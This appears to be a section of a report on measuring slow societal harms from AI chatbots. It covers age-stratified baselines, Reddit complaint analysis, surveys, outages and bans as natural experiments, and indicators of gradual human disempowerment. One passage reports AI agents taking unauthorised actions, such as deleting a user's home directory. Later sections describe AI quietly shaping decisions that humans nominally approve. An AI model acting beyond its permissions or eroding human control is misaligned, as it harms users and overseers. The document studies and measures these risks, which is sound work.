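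An analyst could measure the behaviour of the chatbot with ready verdicts by estimating how many moral questions a year it gives a verdict on before asking for the user's view. Nobody has published figures that could be used to estimate how many people lose the ability to judge for themselves, so the outcome would be unclassifiable under this method.

### Separate baselines for different ages

An average can hide a change in one group even when exposure is known. Williams and Scurrell argue that developers test AI for a typical adult, although many users are children, teenagers or old people. They propose continuous monitoring by independent bodies, with a separate baseline for each of six life stages (ages 0 to 7, 8 to 12, 13 to 17, 18 to 25, 26 to 64, and 65 and over). Longer sessions might be harmless in an adult but a sign of dependency in a teenager. Simulated users and expert testers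 would also probe the systems, and their results would help set the baselines.

Suppose teenagers are 5% of users, and 2% of users of every age show signs of dependency. If the rate among teenagers doubles to 4%, the overall rate rises only to 2.1%. A monitor using the earlier formula for conversation logs would need about 315,000 users per period to detect the overall rise, but only about 1,100 teenagers per period to detect the rise among teenagers.

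Separate baselines are also useful for detecting harms that depend on what a person is still learning. An adult who delegates a moral question may lose practice at something she already does well, whereas a 15-year-old may never learn to do it. Williams and Scurrell treat this as a hypothesis because most research on delegating mental tasks to machines has been on adults. They want alarms to depend on how severe cases are as well as how many there are, so that one grave case involving a vulnerable user could trigger an investigation.

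The effects of age are hard to separate from those of generation. If 15-year-olds rely on chatbots more than 40-year-olds do, they may grow out of it, or they may keep the habit because they grew up with the technology. Comparing 15-year-olds in 2026 with 15-year-olds in 2031 would help, but anything else that changed in those five years could also explain a difference. A person's age equals the survey year minus their birth year, so no survey can fully separate the effects of age, generation and survey year without an outside assumption.

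### What people post about AI

People often complain online long before a journalist or researcher takes an interest. Rowe and colleagues, from Google and the University of Edinburgh, built a system to sort such complaints. They collected 5.7 million posts from 1,000 Reddit forums, dated between January 2025 and June 2026. A language model picked out 575,000 posts about harm from AI, summarised each and extracted its main concepts. It then merged similar concepts, arranged them into 12 categories with 47 subcategories, and assigned every post to one or more.

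When the researchers checked 100 posts, 70% of those the model had selected really were about harm from AI. The model was set to include doubtful posts so that it would miss few real ones. Ordinary frustration with a product appeared in 45% of the posts about harm, errors and fabrications in 16%, and psychological distress in 14%. Three concerns had grown faster than the collection as a whole, at least for a time:

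- AI agents that took unauthorised actions or exposed private data, such as one that deleted a user's home directory.
- Employers who made staff use AI before it could do the work, leaving them to correct its output.
- Grief over AI companions that a company had changed or withdrawn, which appeared in about 8,500 posts.

Posts about grief surged in August 2025, when OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5, and again in February 2026, when it retired GPT-4o for good. Rowe and colleagues found no equivalent harm in the expert lists they reviewed. They report that the effects of such changes appeared in the data within days, and argue that how soon a harm appears depends on when people choose to disclose it rather than on research or publishing schedules.

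That is plausible for a sudden harm that people recognise, if someone runs the system continuously. Readers of this study learned of the August 2025 surge in October 2026, 14 months later. The categories also came from all 18 months of posts, so they can't show whether the system would have recognised a new kind of complaint in the first week it appeared.

The categories may also miss a slow harm in its early stages. After merging, the researchers had 43,000 concepts and used the 20,000 most common to build the categories, but a new harm is likely to be among the rare concepts at first. A monitor could also list the rare concepts that are growing fastest, though this would produce more false alarms.

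Reddit's users tend to be young, male, American and highly educated. More than 70% of the posts concerned harm to the poster, and complaints about harm to society, such as the concentration of power, were too few to form a category. People can usually tell that an agent deleted their files, but they would struggle to connect a change in public morality with any particular product.

### Harm that nobody has noticed

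A complaint appears online only after a user notices the harm, connects it with AI and decides to write about it. A faster monitoring system shortens only the time after the user posts. In the experiment by Teng and colleagues, people whose moral judgements had shifted found the chatbot no more convincing than a neutral one, so they would have had nothing to post about.

Other people sometimes notice a change in a user before the user does. A user's brother may find that she now gives him reasons she didn't use to give, and a teacher may find that a whole class makes the same argument. In drug safety, doctors report side effects that patients haven't recognised. Those monitoring AI could similarly ask a fixed panel of teachers, counsellors and clergy the same questions every three months. The panel should also rate some old examples again each time, to show any drift in its own standards.

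People may also discover that they depend on a chatbot when it stops working. During an outage of the companion service Character.AI, posts in its Reddit forum rose to more than 30 times the usual hourly number, according to the *Frontier AI Trends Report* from the UK government's AI Security Institute. Many users described anxiety, restlessness or lost sleep. Such posts can reveal a reliance that users had not mentioned before, but people also complain when a useful service fails, and those who post may be the most attached.

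### Surveys and official statistics

Surveys can reach people who never post or complain. In a survey of 2,028 people chosen to match the UK census, the AI Security Institute found that 33% had used AI for emotional purposes in the past year, while 8% did so weekly and 4% daily. The Oxford Internet Institute's *UK adults increasingly seek emotional support and companionship from AI* reports that 67% of respondents trusted language models for health information.

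These figures are starting points, and the surveys would have to be repeated to reveal a trend. With about 2,000 people in each survey, researchers could reliably detect a rise in daily emotional use from 4% to about 6%, but not to 5%. For a moral attitude, the smallest change they could reliably detect between two such surveys is 0.09 standard deviations. A drift of 0.01 standard deviations a month would reach that size in 9 months, so a yearly survey could show it after 12 months, and analysis might take another three. If permanent shocks of 0.03 standard deviations also move opinion every month, detecting the drift would take nearly six years, as calculated earlier.

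Even surveys that match the census on age and sex may miss people who are too busy, ill or distrustful to take part, and most exclude children. Surveys also cover only the harms their designers thought to ask about.

Official statistics cover nearly everyone, but only on matters that governments record. Registrars count deaths, schools report exam results, and statistical offices publish surveys of work and how people spend their time. Officials check and adjust the figures before publishing them, often many months after the events. The records seldom show whether a person used AI, so they can reveal a change in society but usually can't link it to AI users.

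Small changes in large totals are also hard to detect. Suppose a country records 6,000 deaths a year from some cause. Chance alone typically moves the total by about 77, and an increase from one year to the next would have to be about 300, or 5%, to have an 80% chance of being statistically significant. A longer series can reveal a smaller trend. If an annual figure normally varies by 3%, the usual formula for a straight-line trend gives about 5 years to detect an extra rise of 3% a year and nearly 10 years to detect one of 1% a year.

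### When almost everyone uses AI

Researchers studying rofecoxib eventually compared patients who took the drug with patients who didn't. If nearly everyone uses chatbots or lives among people who do, there will be no unexposed group to compare with. Researchers can still look for natural experiments, which are places or times where access to chatbots differs for reasons unrelated to the outcome.

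The usual calculation, called difference-in-differences, is the one that Yuan and colleagues used for Replika users. If group A gains or loses access and group B doesn't, the estimated effect is

(A after − A before) − (B after − B before)

The result is valid only if the two groups would otherwise have changed by the same amount.

#### National bans

In 2023, an order from Italy's data protection authority led OpenAI to block ChatGPT there for about four weeks. The economists David Kreitmeir and Paul Raschky compared programmers in Italy with programmers elsewhere in Europe. Output in Italy fell by about half over the first two working days and then recovered. Use of tools for getting round the block increased, so a ban reduces access less than it appears to.

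A ban in one country is also a single case, however many people live there, because a local election or scandal in the same month could produce the same result. Researchers can check for this by repeating the calculation for each comparison country as if it had imposed the ban. With 19 comparison countries, the country with the ban would have the most extreme result by chance about one time in 20.

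#### Outages

An outage cuts off everyone at once, so researchers compare it with similar times when the service was working. *GenAI-Induced Retail Herding* uses 21 full ChatGPT outages in 2023 and 2024 to study whether access to the chatbot makes small investors trade alike. For each five-minute interval of an outage, it compares trading in a stock with trading in the same stock at the same time on the previous five trading days. This controls for lasting differences between stocks and for the normal pattern of trading over the day.

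*AI Downtime as Digital Disruption*, a working paper that has not been peer-reviewed, treats the December 2024 outage as a natural experiment on reliance. It uses Reddit discussions to argue that dependence on AI combines emotional attachment, practical need and changed habits of thought.

An outage works like a very short deactivation experiment, so it can reveal only effects that appear within minutes or hours of losing access.

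#### Staggered adoption

Comparing people who start using AI at different times can track changes over a longer period. *The Impact of LLM Adoption on Online User Behavior* follows a panel of web users through 2022 and 2023 and compares how their browsing changes after they adopt a language model. Their use of search engines gradually fell by more than 20%, and small websites lost visits. A study that ended a few weeks after adoption would have missed much of this.

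But people choose when to start using ChatGPT, so this comparison has the same weakness as the Replika comparison. A new job, for example, could lead someone both to try it and to search for different things.

Comparisons between new and earlier adopters of AI can miss its effect completely. Suppose AI lowers a town's score on a test of moral reasoning by one point for every year of use. Town A adopts it at the start of 2023 and town B at the start of 2026. During 2026 both scores fall by one point, so the comparison shows no effect. Researchers avoid this error by comparing new adopters only with people or places that have not yet adopted AI, but these are becoming rarer.

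After that, they can compare heavy with light use. If 90% of people in one town use chatbots and 60% in another, exposure differs by 30 percentage points. If the harm is proportional to exposure, a drift of 0.01 standard deviations a month among users becomes a difference of 0.003 a month between the towns, which takes 3.3 times as long to detect. The two towns must also be similar in other respects.

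### Indicators of gradual disempowerment

Some researchers worry more about people losing influence over society than about harm to individual users. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit et al., 2025) describes how this could happen. Economies, cultures and governments have served people partly because they needed them as workers, creators and officials. If AI takes over those roles, institutions may keep functioning well while responding less and less to what people want.

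*Who's in Charge?* warns that economically and culturally important work could drift away from human values before AI replaces the people who nominally do it. Teams of people and AI may outcompete people working alone, even if the AI's values shape much of what the teams produce.

*Gradual Disempowerment* proposes indicators for the economy, culture and politics. The economic indicators include AI's share of national income, counted separately from labour and capital, the fraction of major corporate decisions made mainly by AI, and the amount AI spends without supervision. The cultural indicators include AI's share of widely consumed content, how many people have relationships with AI, and how deep those relationships are. The political indicators include the complexity of legislation, the role of AI in courts, policymaking and security, and whether democratic procedures still affect outcomes.

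Most of these have no established measurement yet, but some have partial substitutes:

| Proposed indicator | Available measurement | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Decisions and spending by AI | Published tools that let AI agents carry out financial transactions | A published tool may have few users |
| AI's share of widely consumed content | Share of web pages with AI text, about 24% in August 2026 | Few people may read those pages |
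| Relationships between people and AI | Surveys of emotional use, such as the UK's 4% daily | Frequency doesn't show how deep the relationship is |
| Complexity of legislation | Length of new laws and number of cross-references | Laws can grow complex for other reasons |

The AI Security Institute classified over 1,000 finance-related tools by how much autonomy they give AI. Between December 2024 and July 2025, new tools increasingly allowed AI to carry out transactions as well as read data.

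*Who's in Charge?* describes a problem that counting decisions by who formally makes them would miss. If a manager approves 99% of an AI's recommendations, the company's records will show that a person decided every time. She may agree because the advice is good or because she no longer checks it. An auditor could insert a few clearly flawed recommendations, make sure none are carried out, and record how many she rejects. Repeating this every year would measure human control without relying on job titles.

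Others have proposed similar tracking. The Effective Altruism Forum post *I started with a workplace question* calls for indicators of how often AI shapes consequential decisions and how much influence people retain. The public dashboard *Tracking AI Influence* is intended to bring together indicators for the economy, culture and society.

#### What public bodies track

The AI Security Institute's first trends report, published on 18 December 2025, covers emotional use, financial tools and politics, according to the UK government's *Frontier AI Trends report factsheet* (2025). In the week before the 2024 general election, 32% of British chatbot users, equivalent to 13% of eligible voters, researched election topics with AI. In an experiment, people who used AI to learn about political issues gained as much accurate knowledge as people who searched the internet themselves.

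The AI Security Institute concentrates on effects closely tied to what AI can do and leaves aside more diffuse economic and environmental ones, so its report covers little of what Kulveit and colleagues want to measure. The institute's *Navigating the uncharted* acknowledges a lack of reliable data on how different sectors use advanced AI and what effects this has. In May 2026 the institute announced a partnership with Microsoft that includes research on how society can adapt to AI.

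### How soon outside monitoring could give warning

The delay in detecting a change through online posts depends on how many people complain. The 8,500 posts about lost companions average about 470 a month. If posts arrived independently, a monitor comparing two months could detect an increase of about 18%. Complaints that grew by 2% a month would take 8 or 9 months to increase that much. Posts tend to come in bursts after news events, so the real delay would probably be longer.

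| Source | What it could detect | Delay |
|---|---|---|
| Incident databases | Conspicuous harm to identifiable people | Days to weeks after press coverage |
| Exposure-adjusted yearly comparison | A large change in a known harm | Up to about 16 months, if analysis takes 4 months after the year ends |
| Online posts | A sudden harm that users recognise | Days, if someone is monitoring continuously |
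| Online posts | A recognised harm growing by 2% a month | 8 months or more |
| Yearly survey of 2,000 people | Opinion drifting by 0.01 standard deviations a month | 15 months to 6 years |
| Official statistics | An extra change of 1% to 3% a year | 5 to 10 years, plus up to a year for publication |
| Outages and short bans | Effects that reverse within hours or weeks | Days or weeks of data, plus a few months for analysis |

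Apart from the outages and bans, these sources can show that something has changed but rarely that AI caused it. For rofecoxib, researchers took nearly four years after the first published trial to settle the cause, even though they knew the dose and the diagnosis and could still recruit people who weren't taking the drug. If a survey found that people had become worse at reasoning about moral questions, establishing whether chatbots were responsible could easily take as long. It would be faster if researchers had begun testing people's moral reasoning in some schools or towns before chatbots became common there.
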